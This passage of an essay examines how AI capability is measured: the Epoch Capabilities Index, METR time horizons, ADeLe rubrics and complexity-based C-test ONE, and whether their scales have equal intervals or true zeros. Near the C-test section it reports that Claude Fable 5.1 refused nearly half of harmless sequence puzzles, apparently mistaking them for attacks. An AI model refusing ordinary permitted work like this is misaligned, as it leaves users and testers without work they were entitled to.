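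*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a case where the two would be difficult to separate. An open system, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, scored 75.56% on a public ARC-AGI-3 competition leaderboard, using software that let it save confirmed rules and reusable scripts in files. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training, not to any single component. The competition had its own hardware and time limits, so the score isn't comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's.

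With separate rows, a tester could run several systems with several harnesses and estimate an effect for each system, each harness and each combination. If the combination effects were negligible, one ability estimate per system would be enough. The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that they aren't negligible, so a claim about capability should specify the harness.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can overstate progress. On ARC Prize's results page, OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 rises from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the first score comes from the official harness and the second from an adapted one. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the official harness, so about 37 points of the apparent gain came from the change of harness.

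## The Epoch Capabilities Index: a single scale built from many benchmarks

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to become too easy within one to three years, so a long record of AI progress has to combine many of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this by treating each benchmark as an item in a two-parameter item response model.

Anson Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind, whose systems the index ranks, funded the paper, and two of its researchers co-wrote it. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent Epoch product.

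### How the method joins benchmarks

The expected score of system m on benchmark b is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b))$$

Here σ is the logistic curve, C is the system's capability (the θ of other item response models), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, or discrimination. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a system from solving few of them to solving most, so the slope is steep.

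Suppose a system scores 73% on an old benchmark and 12% on a new one, and both have a slope of 1. The system is then 1 unit above the old benchmark and 2 units below the new one, so the new one is 3 units harder. If a later system scores 50% on the new benchmark, it must be 3 units above the old one, and we can predict that it would score 95% on the old one without testing it.

Ho and colleagues made many such comparisons at once:

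1. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Some came from Epoch's own tests, which use consistent setups, and others from outside sources, whose setups vary. They left out systems with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.
2. They fixed the origin and the unit, which the data leave open, by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.
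3. They searched for the values that made the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. They also added a small penalty on large parameter values (regularisation), which prevents extreme estimates where data are sparse.

The fit has only about five scores for each of its 253 free parameters. Because it uses one average per benchmark, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count twice, even though no system's answers had changed. The paper acknowledges this drawback.

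### Results of the original fit

GPT-4 had an estimated capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 had 2.09 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The best systems improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks and refitted the model 100 times, 95% of the growth rates were between 0.43 and 0.64, so the average rate doesn't depend on any one benchmark.

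The single number predicted scores fairly well. The average R², the share of variation in scores that the fit explains, was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Estimates for the newest benchmarks are less reliable because few systems do well on them, which leaves most scores on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think the fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

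The errors show some specialization by developer. Several of Anthropic's Claude systems did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google DeepMind's Gemini systems showed the opposite pattern. In an earlier analysis of much the same data, Greg Burnham of Epoch found a second component that he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A user who needs one of these skills should therefore look at the separate benchmarks as well as the index.

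Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the systems that had both measures, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

A further test checked for signs that developers had tuned their systems to particular benchmarks. Estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on recent benchmarks with scores published by a leading developer than on other recent benchmarks. That is less than three months of progress, and splitting the benchmarks at random often produced differences as large.

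### The index in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer version that keeps the same formula but fits it with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each system. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The two were about 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit is roughly 24 points, and the paper's growth rate of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

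Benchmarks with the same difficulty can have different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the first version of ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4. A system needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 systems, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch rescales scores to allow for guessing and known errors. For example, 40% of the items in an early version of FrontierMath's hardest tier had errors, so a raw score of 30% counts as 50%. For each system, Epoch uses the highest score on each benchmark across settings such as the amount of reasoning. This shows what a system can do at its best, but it favours systems tested at many settings, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

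The table gives some values from the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026.

| System | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

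The last two intervals overlap almost completely, so even the order of these systems is uncertain. The anchors have no intervals because Epoch sets their values by definition.

The highest value has since risen to 173, according to Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5*. The same page lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 152, up from 150 in the September data. Epoch refits all the values together whenever it adds results, so a system's value can change even if nobody tests it again. This two-point change equals almost two months of progress at the recent pace.

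### Whether a point is always the same amount

Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale linear. It says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend means faster progress. Both claims require an interval scale, and the intervals depend on the assumed link function.

Ho and colleagues tried a clipped linear link as an alternative to the logistic one. With the clipped link, a score stays at 0% below some level of capability, then rises linearly until it reaches 100%. In cross-validation, the R² was 0.868 with the clipped linear link and 0.864 with the logistic one, so the data give little reason to choose between them. But the two links imply very different intervals for scores near 0% and 100%.

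This check compared how well the links fit, not the capability estimates they produce. Calculating the growth rate and the 2024 acceleration with both links would be more useful. The overall trend would probably hold, because the two links are similar for scores between about 20% and 80%, but small gaps between leading systems are less likely to hold.

The model also assumes that benchmark curves differ only in difficulty and slope. This is harder to defend for whole benchmarks than for single items, because a benchmark's curve is the average of its items' curves. If half the items are easy and half are very hard, scores will rise to about 50%, stay there while systems improve, and then rise again, which no logistic curve does.

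In the original paper, Ho and colleagues added older data and estimated capabilities of 1.01 for GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5. They concluded that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although these values give a ratio of about 1.6. Many people, however, had found the earlier step more impressive.

The paper offers two explanations. Many notable systems came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so people saw the second step in small stages, and the estimates for early systems are unreliable because data are sparse. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, offers a third explanation. He argues that the model's assumptions produced the intervals and there was never any reason to expect them to match people's impressions. Those impressions are not an interval scale either, so the conflict doesn't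 show that the index is wrong, but it is a reason not to describe equal steps as equally impressive.

### Did progress accelerate, or did the benchmarks change?

In the original paper, Ho and colleagues found that the best systems gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, a 1.95-fold acceleration. This fell just short of the factor of 2 they had set for detecting an acceleration. Their method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

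Lewis argues that the apparent acceleration could come from the benchmarks. His argument has four steps:

- Designers make benchmarks that can distinguish current systems and those expected soon, so benchmarks change along with the systems. Most of the many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of the reasoning systems that appeared that year.
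- The newer benchmarks discriminate more sharply. Lewis ran Epoch's code and found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without regularisation.
- The model can separate changes in systems from changes in benchmarks only by assuming that all benchmarks have the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching.
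- If that assumption is wrong, the change of benchmarks may have turned the scale towards what the new systems do best, which would make steady progress look like an acceleration.

The second step isn't enough by itself, because the slope parameter corrects for differences in sharpness. Suppose capability rises steadily by 1 unit a year. The log-odds of the score then rise by 1 a year on an old benchmark with a slope of 1, and by 1.5 a year on a new one with a slope of 1.5. If the fit estimates the new slope correctly, dividing by it gives the true rate of 1 unit a year. If the fit instead estimates the new slope as 1, progress would appear to have become 50% faster. Lewis's explanation therefore works only if the fit underestimates the new slopes or the new benchmarks measure a somewhat different ability.

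Comparing the slopes of two benchmarks requires systems with informative scores on both, and there may be few of them. In data that Epoch AI published for an earlier version of the index, only five systems had scores on both GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder mathematics test. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. Scores so close to the ends of the range provide little information about relative slopes, so the fit links the two benchmarks mainly through others of intermediate difficulty.

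Lewis also points to WeirdML, which showed no acceleration. It is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so a change in the mix of benchmarks could not have affected it. Epoch AI's alternative explanation is that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. Epoch AI also notes that only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning systems, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

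In its September analysis, Epoch AI reported that the best reasoning systems had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other systems. But the 6-point figure is an average over two different years, as the best non-reasoning systems gained only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then 11 points in the following twelve months.

Reasoning systems therefore can't account for the whole acceleration. Consistent with Lewis's explanation, a change in benchmarks could have affected both kinds of system. But progress may also really have sped up before the first reasoning systems came out, or GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that its rivals needed a year to catch up. GPT-4's interval is more than 9 points wide, so the flat first year is uncertain.

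Lewis concedes that his evidence is far from conclusive. It would look the same if benchmarks had become sharper, the model had corrected for this properly, and progress had really accelerated. Older benchmarks may also have shallow slopes only because most systems in the data are recent and score near the maximum on them. He did not refit the index on earlier or later benchmarks alone, because he expected the smaller data sets to be too noisy to show a change in trend.

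His argument is better read as a reason to doubt the size of the acceleration than as evidence that there was none. A stronger test would run systems from before and after 2024 on the same large set of items, ranging in difficulty from ones GPT-4 could solve to ones only current systems can.

### Epoch's case and outside checks

Epoch's main argument for the index is practical. Building the index requires no new tests, no votes on which answer is better and no measurements of how long people take to complete tasks. Its scores also don't rely on assumptions about release dates or training computation, so analysts can use them to study how capability relates to either without circular reasoning.

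Developers may publish only their best results, so Epoch AI adds its own tests and those of independent leaderboards, which report results whether good or bad. Epoch AI acknowledges in its FAQ that developers can still tune systems to benchmarks, and says there is some evidence that this is more common among open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download. The index may therefore understate how far open-weight systems trail proprietary ones.

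A reader of Epoch's launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, questioned the exclusion of systems from before 2023. He argued that adding older systems and benchmarks would show whether the method still works once today's benchmarks become too easy. In the paper's analysis of this kind, adding the older data lowered growth from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, but growth still sped up by a factor of about 1.7 in mid-2024. The index can therefore cover a longer period, though its growth rate depends on where the data begin.

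The best outside check of the intervals is the comparison with time horizons, because METR's scale is based on how long each task takes people. The R² of 0.85 shows that equal steps in capability roughly matched equal multiples of the horizon, but not whether capability itself grows with the horizon or with its logarithm. The same comparison would be a weaker check of the current index, because METR's time horizons are now among the 59 benchmarks used to calculate it.

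Lewis found that the index correlates at about 0.97 with the systems' ranks on it, so replacing every value with its rank would leave most charts looking similar. This is reassuring about the general picture, but it also shows that such a high correlation is little evidence about intervals. Ranks are a poor measure of the speed of progress because they depend on how many systems developers happen to release.

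*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* recalculated the index with more benchmarks and human results. It removed eight benchmarks that people find easy and treated each reasoning setting as a separate system instead of taking the best score. The resulting values differ from Epoch's even though both versions use the same two anchors, so sharing anchors doesn't make versions of the index interchangeable.

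Anthropic has its own version of the index. The online reference page *Epoch AI* reports that this version covers about 300 systems and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so the two indices aren't directly comparable.

### Uses that need only order, and uses that need intervals

Many uses of the index need only the order of systems, not equal spacing between points on the scale. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-4 led for roughly a year, while the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Any increasing transformation of the index would give the same durations. It would also leave unchanged the time by which one developer trails another. In the September data, Kimi K3, a Chinese system released in July 2026, had 157.3 points. The best systems had first passed that level in March, so Kimi K3 was about four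 months behind. This figure is approximate because the intervals overlap.

Predicting a missing benchmark score doesn't require it either, since a different spacing with matching curves gives the same predictions.

Order can also be used to compare the money or computation that systems need to reach the same capability. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on a different composite index at about 40% of the cost per task. Ho and colleagues compared training computation by looking for later systems that reached the same narrow range of capability with less of it. The computation required fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, depending on the range, with a median of about 10. Their main method instead assumed that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, which requires an interval scale. It gave a factor of about 6, but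 this estimate was also very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50.

A straight-line forecast requires a scale with equal intervals, because the same history can be straight on one scale and curved on another. Comparing the size of two steps or the pace of progress in two periods also requires equal intervals. Epoch AI's September trend, extended to early December 2026, gives 169 points, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175. The current best score, 173, is within that range, which supports the forecast on Epoch's scale but doesn't show that the scale has equal intervals.

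According to Globaia, METR used the trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index in its November 2026 assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at the company. Using the trend this way requires an interval scale. Most of the benchmarks behind Anthropic's version are also internal, so outsiders can't check whether a change in the benchmarks contributed to the trend.

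## Scales whose item difficulty is set before testing

Values on the Epoch index shift as results for other systems are added. Testers can avoid this by setting the difficulty of every item before any system attempts it. They then plot a system's success rate against difficulty and define its ability as the difficulty at which success falls to a chosen rate, usually 50%. If a system solves 90% of the items at difficulty 1, 75% at difficulty 2, 50% at difficulty 3 and 20% at difficulty 4, its ability is 3, however well other systems do.

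A scale whose item difficulty is set before testing can also rank items that no system can solve yet. Hofmann and colleagues' adaptive test gave all such items the same maximum difficulty because item response models can't rank them.

When item difficulty is set before testing, ability is a point on the difficulty scale, so it has equal intervals or a true zero only if difficulty does. Researchers have set difficulty by timing people on the items, by rating what each item demands, and by estimating how much searching it would take to find the answer.

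### Time horizons

METR measures a task's difficulty by t, the time a human expert needs for it, and fits a logistic curve to each system's results:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here h is the system's 50% time horizon, because a task with t = h gives P = 50%. The slope α determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons for 80% success were about one-fifth as long as those for 50%. With that slope, a system with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes would succeed on 80% of 20-minute tasks, 20% of 500-minute tasks and 6% of 2,500-minute tasks.

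The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come from two existing suites, HCAST and RE-Bench, and a set of shorter software tasks called SWAA. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. It uses estimates for some tasks that lack reliable times. Each AI system attempts each task six times.

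In a METR note from January 2026, one of the measure's main authors describes the time horizon as an amount of serial human labour. METR would therefore count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can work alone for two hours, because systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A system with a two-hour horizon can have a chance of success far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The time a task takes people therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for an AI system, and a horizon depends on which tasks of each length METR includes.

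In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes (about 12 hours) for its successor, Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a wide 95% interval for the Opus 4.6 figure, from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newest systems failed few of the tasks in METR's suite, and in May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

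METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks. It also reports that the best systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows tenfold in a year.

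### Whether capability is proportional to minutes

Minutes form a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that Opus 4.6's horizon is about 2.5 times Opus 4.5's. But if capability were proportional to the horizon, the single update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which added 426 minutes, would be a greater advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which took the horizon from zero to 293 minutes. Lewis finds this implausible.

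This comparison depends on an uncertain number, and at the lower end of the interval Opus 4.6 gained only about 25 minutes. But in another of Lewis's examples, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 30 times as large in minutes as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, whereas the original paper on Epoch's index called the later step "possibly twice as large". The same problem arises with any quantity that keeps doubling, because its latest doubling adds about as much as all its previous growth.

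The same step looks ordinary on a logarithmic scale. Opus 4.6's time horizon is 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5's, which is more than eight doublings above one minute.

Lewis's explanation for the exponential growth is about people, not AI. Studies of response times usually find that the time people need follows a lognormal distribution. A common model has time grow exponentially with the gap between a task's difficulty, d, and the person's ability, a:

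$$t=10^{\,d-a}$$

A task that is one unit harder takes the same person ten times as long. If the difficulty of the tasks an AI system masters rises by a constant half unit each year, its horizon rises from 10 minutes to 32, then 100, then 316.

Some of METR's data fit this model. Different people's times on the same task vary roughly lognormally. METR's own engineers were also about ten times as fast as contractors on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code, though much of that lead may come from already knowing the code. If Lewis is right, a task's duration depends on who is timed, so a "two-hour task" would become a one-hour task if METR hired more able people, or a four-hour task if it hired less able ones.

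There are still reasons to treat task time as a direct measure of capability. METR timed people separately from the AI systems, so the growth in minutes did not have to be exponential. Employers also pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can do tasks twice as long might be about twice as productive. Lewis allows that our intuitions may compress ability, as our senses compress brightness and loudness. If so, steady gains on a test would be exponential gains in capability.

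But this reading would also have to apply to people, which implies that a doctoral student in mathematics is many orders of magnitude better at the subject than a child learning times tables. Horizons also seem only loosely linked to productivity. They rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software developers found effects of AI on their output ranging from −20% to +20%.

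A commenter on *how to game the metr plot*, a post about the measure, finds it circular to assume that the logarithm of task length is the natural scale of competence and then report steady progress on it. This is a fair objection to claims about capability, but it doesn't count against the growth in minutes, which systems that improved only on short tasks would not have shown.

### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

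Capability might be linear in the logarithm of the time horizon even if it isn't proportional to the horizon in minutes. Every tenfold increase in the horizon would then be the same gain in capability. Researchers can partly test this by estimating each task's difficulty from AI systems' answers and comparing the estimate with how long the task takes humans.

*BRIDGE* (2026) fitted a two-parameter item response model to results from several benchmarks and found that a task's difficulty for AI systems rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. It used this relationship to infer human times for new benchmarks from AI results alone, and reproduced METR's exponential trend.

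Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed the relationship between task length and difficulty to be nonlinear. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both findings can hold because a straight line can fit a wide range of times well and still miss a flat stretch within it. Fithian's horizons also predicted results better in cross-validation, so the flat stretch probably isn't noise. A system passing through that range would gain a much longer horizon from a small increase in ability, which could look like an acceleration in progress.

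Lewis finds another possible source of acceleration in the change from one METR task suite to another. The easiest quarter of the tasks are from SWAA and most of the rest are from HCAST. Progress in the share of tasks solved speeds up at about 25%, just as the best systems move from SWAA to HCAST. An HCAST task may require many small steps in sequence, which magnifies differences between systems. On a task with 20 steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 95% to 99% raises the completion rate from 36% to 82%. If HCAST tasks separate systems more sharply than SWAA tasks do, steady progress would appear to accelerate when systems reach HCAST.

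This would also explain why Opus 4.6's horizon falls by about 25% when the data are changed so that it succeeds on every short task it had failed. Without those failures, the fitted curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter time. A system shouldn't seem less able because it does better on easy tasks, so a single logistic curve evidently fits the combined suites poorly.

### How firm the trend is

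*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to include the uncertainty in human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

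We would expect this pattern from a ratio scale with an uncertain unit. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would also change the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most able people, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the trend would understate growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

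In March 2026, METR reported that correcting a statistical mistake had cut recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier systems.

Researchers also disagree about the shape of the trend in minutes. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons by release date and placed recent systems on its straight middle part, where growth is no longer exponential. METR replies that the data show no slowdown, and that when only the early part of an S-curve is visible, small changes in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four trend shapes fit the data about equally well but lead to very different forecasts.

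Results since then fit the faster growth curves better. Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a best horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026, and a working week is about twice that. The new tasks could explain part of the difference, but the difference is hard to reconcile with an S-curve that was already levelling off.

### ADeLe: rating what items demand

GPT-5 always solved some two-hour tasks and never solved others, which a single number for difficulty can't explain. ADeLe, a method that José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026, rates each item on 18 dimensions, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. For each dimension, experts wrote a rubric that describes how much of it an item requires at each level. One dimension, Volume, is a rating of how long the task might take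 a person. It resembles METR's measure, which comes from timing people.

For each dimension, the researchers plot a system's success rate against the level of demand, which gives a profile of 18 abilities instead of a single score. They predict whether the system will solve a new item by comparing its profile with the item's ratings.

The ADeLe Team uses AUROC to report how accurately this method predicted success for 15 systems. AUROC is the chance that the method gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item that the system solved than to a randomly chosen item that it failed. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

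| | Average of 15 systems | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Items from unfamiliar tasks | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The small drop on unfamiliar tasks is the more impressive result, because average benchmark scores give little information about performance on tasks outside the benchmark. But the strongest system tested was OpenAI's 2024 model o1, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful systems have appeared since. The team also found that the initial choice of dimensions mattered little as long as researchers then built predictive models to select the relevant ones, so good predictions are weak evidence that these particular 18 abilities exist.

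The AUROC results are also no evidence that the rubric's levels are equally spaced. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, and a predictor that splits items at certain levels, as decision trees do, would give the same results after any increasing transformation of the levels.

The people who write the rubric choose how many levels it has. Suppose three systems have reasoning abilities of 2, 3 and 4. If the writers split the step between levels 3 and 4 into two, the third system moves to 5, and its lead over the second doubles even though the systems haven't changed. So the levels as they stand are ordinal.

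Conjoint measurement can test whether rating levels are equally spaced. Suppose a system does as well on items rated 2 for reasoning and 4 for knowledge as on items rated 3 for both. The step from 2 to 3 in reasoning then adds as much difficulty as the step from 3 to 4 in knowledge. If the steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5 in reasoning also match that knowledge step, the reasoning levels are equally spaced on an additive scale. The cancellation axioms would have to hold, and the test would need many items with similar ratings on the other 16 dimensions, which ADeLe's ratings make it possible to look for.

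### C-test ONE: difficulty in bits

Timing and rating rely on people, who may be unable to judge items far beyond their own ability. Hernández-Orallo's *Artificiality's First Exam* instead derives difficulty from the theory of computation. In its test, C-test ONE, a system must continue a sequence.

The theory goes back to Leonid Levin, who in 1973 described a search that tries all programs in turn and gives shorter programs more time. It finds a program that is ℓ bits long and runs for τ steps within about 2^ℓ × τ steps. The base-2 logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ τ, so adding one bit to this sum doubles the search time. The Levin complexity of an answer is the lowest value of ℓ + log₂ τ among the programs that produce it.

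C-test ONE replaces the usual simple computer with a reference machine, which is a small language model, and replaces programs with descriptions in ordinary language. If x is the part of the sequence on display and y is the continuation, the difficulty is

$$Kt(y\mid x)=\min_p\{c(p\mid x)+\log_2\tau\}$$

Here p is any description that leads the reference machine from x to y, and τ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes on the way. The term c, measured in bits, is lower when the description is more predictable to the machine. A token to which the machine assigns a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits to c, so common phrases add little. If c is 40 bits and the description takes 1,024 tokens to run, the difficulty is 40 + log₂ 1,024 = 50 bits. If the machine continues the sequence without any description, only the running time counts, and 256 tokens give a difficulty of 8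 bits.

Making a hard item is easier than solving one, because the composer, an AI system that writes the items, starts from the rule. One example lists Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro, and the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The items then pass through three filters:

1. A second use of an AI system checks that the rule gives a consistent sequence. Of 151 items, 107 passed.
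2. A search looks for rival rules of similar cost that continue the sequence differently. With the main reference machine, Qwen3-14B, 71 items had none. The sequence a, b, b, c, c would fail, because "the nth letter n times" continues with c and "one a, then each letter twice" continues with d.
3. Qwen3-14B must produce the continuation from some description. It did so for 51 items, whose difficulties run from 8 to 380 bits.

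Twelve systems then attempted each item three times, and had to give five further terms without a mistake. Across all twelve, success had a rank correlation of −0.79 with difficulty. For the ten systems that the Epoch index covers, ability had a correlation of +0.76 with the index.

These results support the difficulty measure, but much simpler ones do nearly as well. Leaving out the running time gave a correlation of −0.78, and counting only the characters in the simplest stand-alone description gave −0.70. Hernández-Orallo's measure has a clearer advantage over the length of the composer's original rule on the harder half of the items, where their correlations with the six strongest systems' success were −0.48 and −0.31, respectively.

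The test can also include items that every current system usually fails. The strongest system, GPT-5.6 Sol, has a fitted success rate below one third on items of 190 bits or more, and ten certified items are in that range. Ten items are too few to distinguish finely between future systems, but the same process could generate more.

### Whether bits form a ratio scale

Hernández-Orallo presents bits as a ratio scale. Abilities under different reference machines correlate at 0.985 or higher. To check whether the scales also share a zero, he fitted lines between the abilities under each pair of machines in his appendix. The intercepts were +7, +1 and −3 bits, all compatible with zero, and forcing the lines through the origin hardly worsened the fit. Abilities under the weaker Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, so the two scales differ roughly by a constant factor, as feet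 and metres do.

Two features of the analysis make this agreement look stronger than it is. Two small systems have abilities near zero under every machine, which pulls the lines towards the origin. Without these systems, the intercepts are still compatible with zero but are estimated less precisely. Before fitting each system's curve, Hernández-Orallo also added artificial data points that assume the system always succeeds at zero bits, so part of the common zero is built into the method.

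A more direct test is whether the ratio between two systems' abilities stays the same when the reference machine changes. The table lists each system's approximate ability, which is the midpoint between the difficulties at which its fitted success rate is two thirds and one third.

| System | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 239 | 152 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 121 | 78 |
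| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 125 | 98 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's ability is 1.8 to 2.0 times Haiku's under all three machines, which is encouraging. But it is 2.1 times Flash-Lite's under Qwen3-14B and only 1.5 times under Phi-4-reasoning, so Haiku ranks above Flash-Lite under the first machine and below it under the second. With so few items, some of this variation must be noise. The value of 239 is also an extrapolation, because the hardest item that Qwen3-8B certified has a difficulty of 190 bits.

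The zero isn't fully fixed in theory either. If we counted running time in pairs of tokens instead of single tokens, log₂ τ would fall by 1, and so would every difficulty and ability. An offset of 1 bit hardly matters for a system at 160 bits, but it does matter for the two small systems at around 10. Even with a fixed zero, we could measure ability by the amount of searching instead of its logarithm. GPT-5.6 Sol would then be about 2⁷³ times as able as Haiku instead of 1.8 times. As with minutes, the scale type of the unit doesn't determine whether the amount or its logarithm is proportional to capability.

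The choice of reference machine affects the difficulty of single items far more than it affects the ranking of systems. One item has a difficulty of 12 bits under Qwen3-14B, which continued it without help, and 103 bits under Phi-4-reasoning, which needed a hint. Another has a difficulty of 97 bits under Qwen3-14B and 12 under Phi-4-reasoning. On the 28 items that both machines certified, each machine's difficulties predicted its own successes better than the other machine's did. The two sets of difficulties predicted the successes of the twelve other systems about equally well. Difficulty in bits is therefore independent of the systems under test only if the reference machine is not one of them, which is why Hernández-Orallo excludes that machine from the systems tested.

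Refusals also make the listed abilities harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of 213 attempts, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified cryptic items as attacks. Hernández-Orallo used a version that passes refused requests to another model, which seems to have supplied about two fifths of the replies. The ability listed for Fable therefore partly reflects the other model's performance.

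All the items are sequences, with text in English and mostly Western content. A system could be good at finding the rule behind a sequence but poor at planning or repairing software, and its ability in bits would not show this. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step, with difficulty set by the complexity of the solution. If a system's ability in bits were about the same in games as in sequences, there would be more reason to think that bits measure something general.

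## Validity: whether a scale measures the capability it is named after

A scale can have equal intervals and a true zero and still measure something other than the attribute in its name. If a teacher used a ruler to measure the feet of pupils aged five to eleven, the results would correlate with how well the pupils read, because older children have longer feet and read better. The measurements would satisfy every axiom for length and form a ratio scale, but they would not measure reading.

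A mathematics benchmark can go wrong in the same way. Suppose success on a multiple-choice test depends only on exam skill, such as recognizing stock question types and ruling out implausible options, while success on unfamiliar proofs depends only on mathematical skill. Suppose also that both tests follow the Rasch model exactly and every item has a difficulty of 0.

| System | Exam skill | Mathematical skill | Multiple-choice test | Unfamiliar proofs |
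|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% |
| H | 0 | 2 | 50% | 88% |

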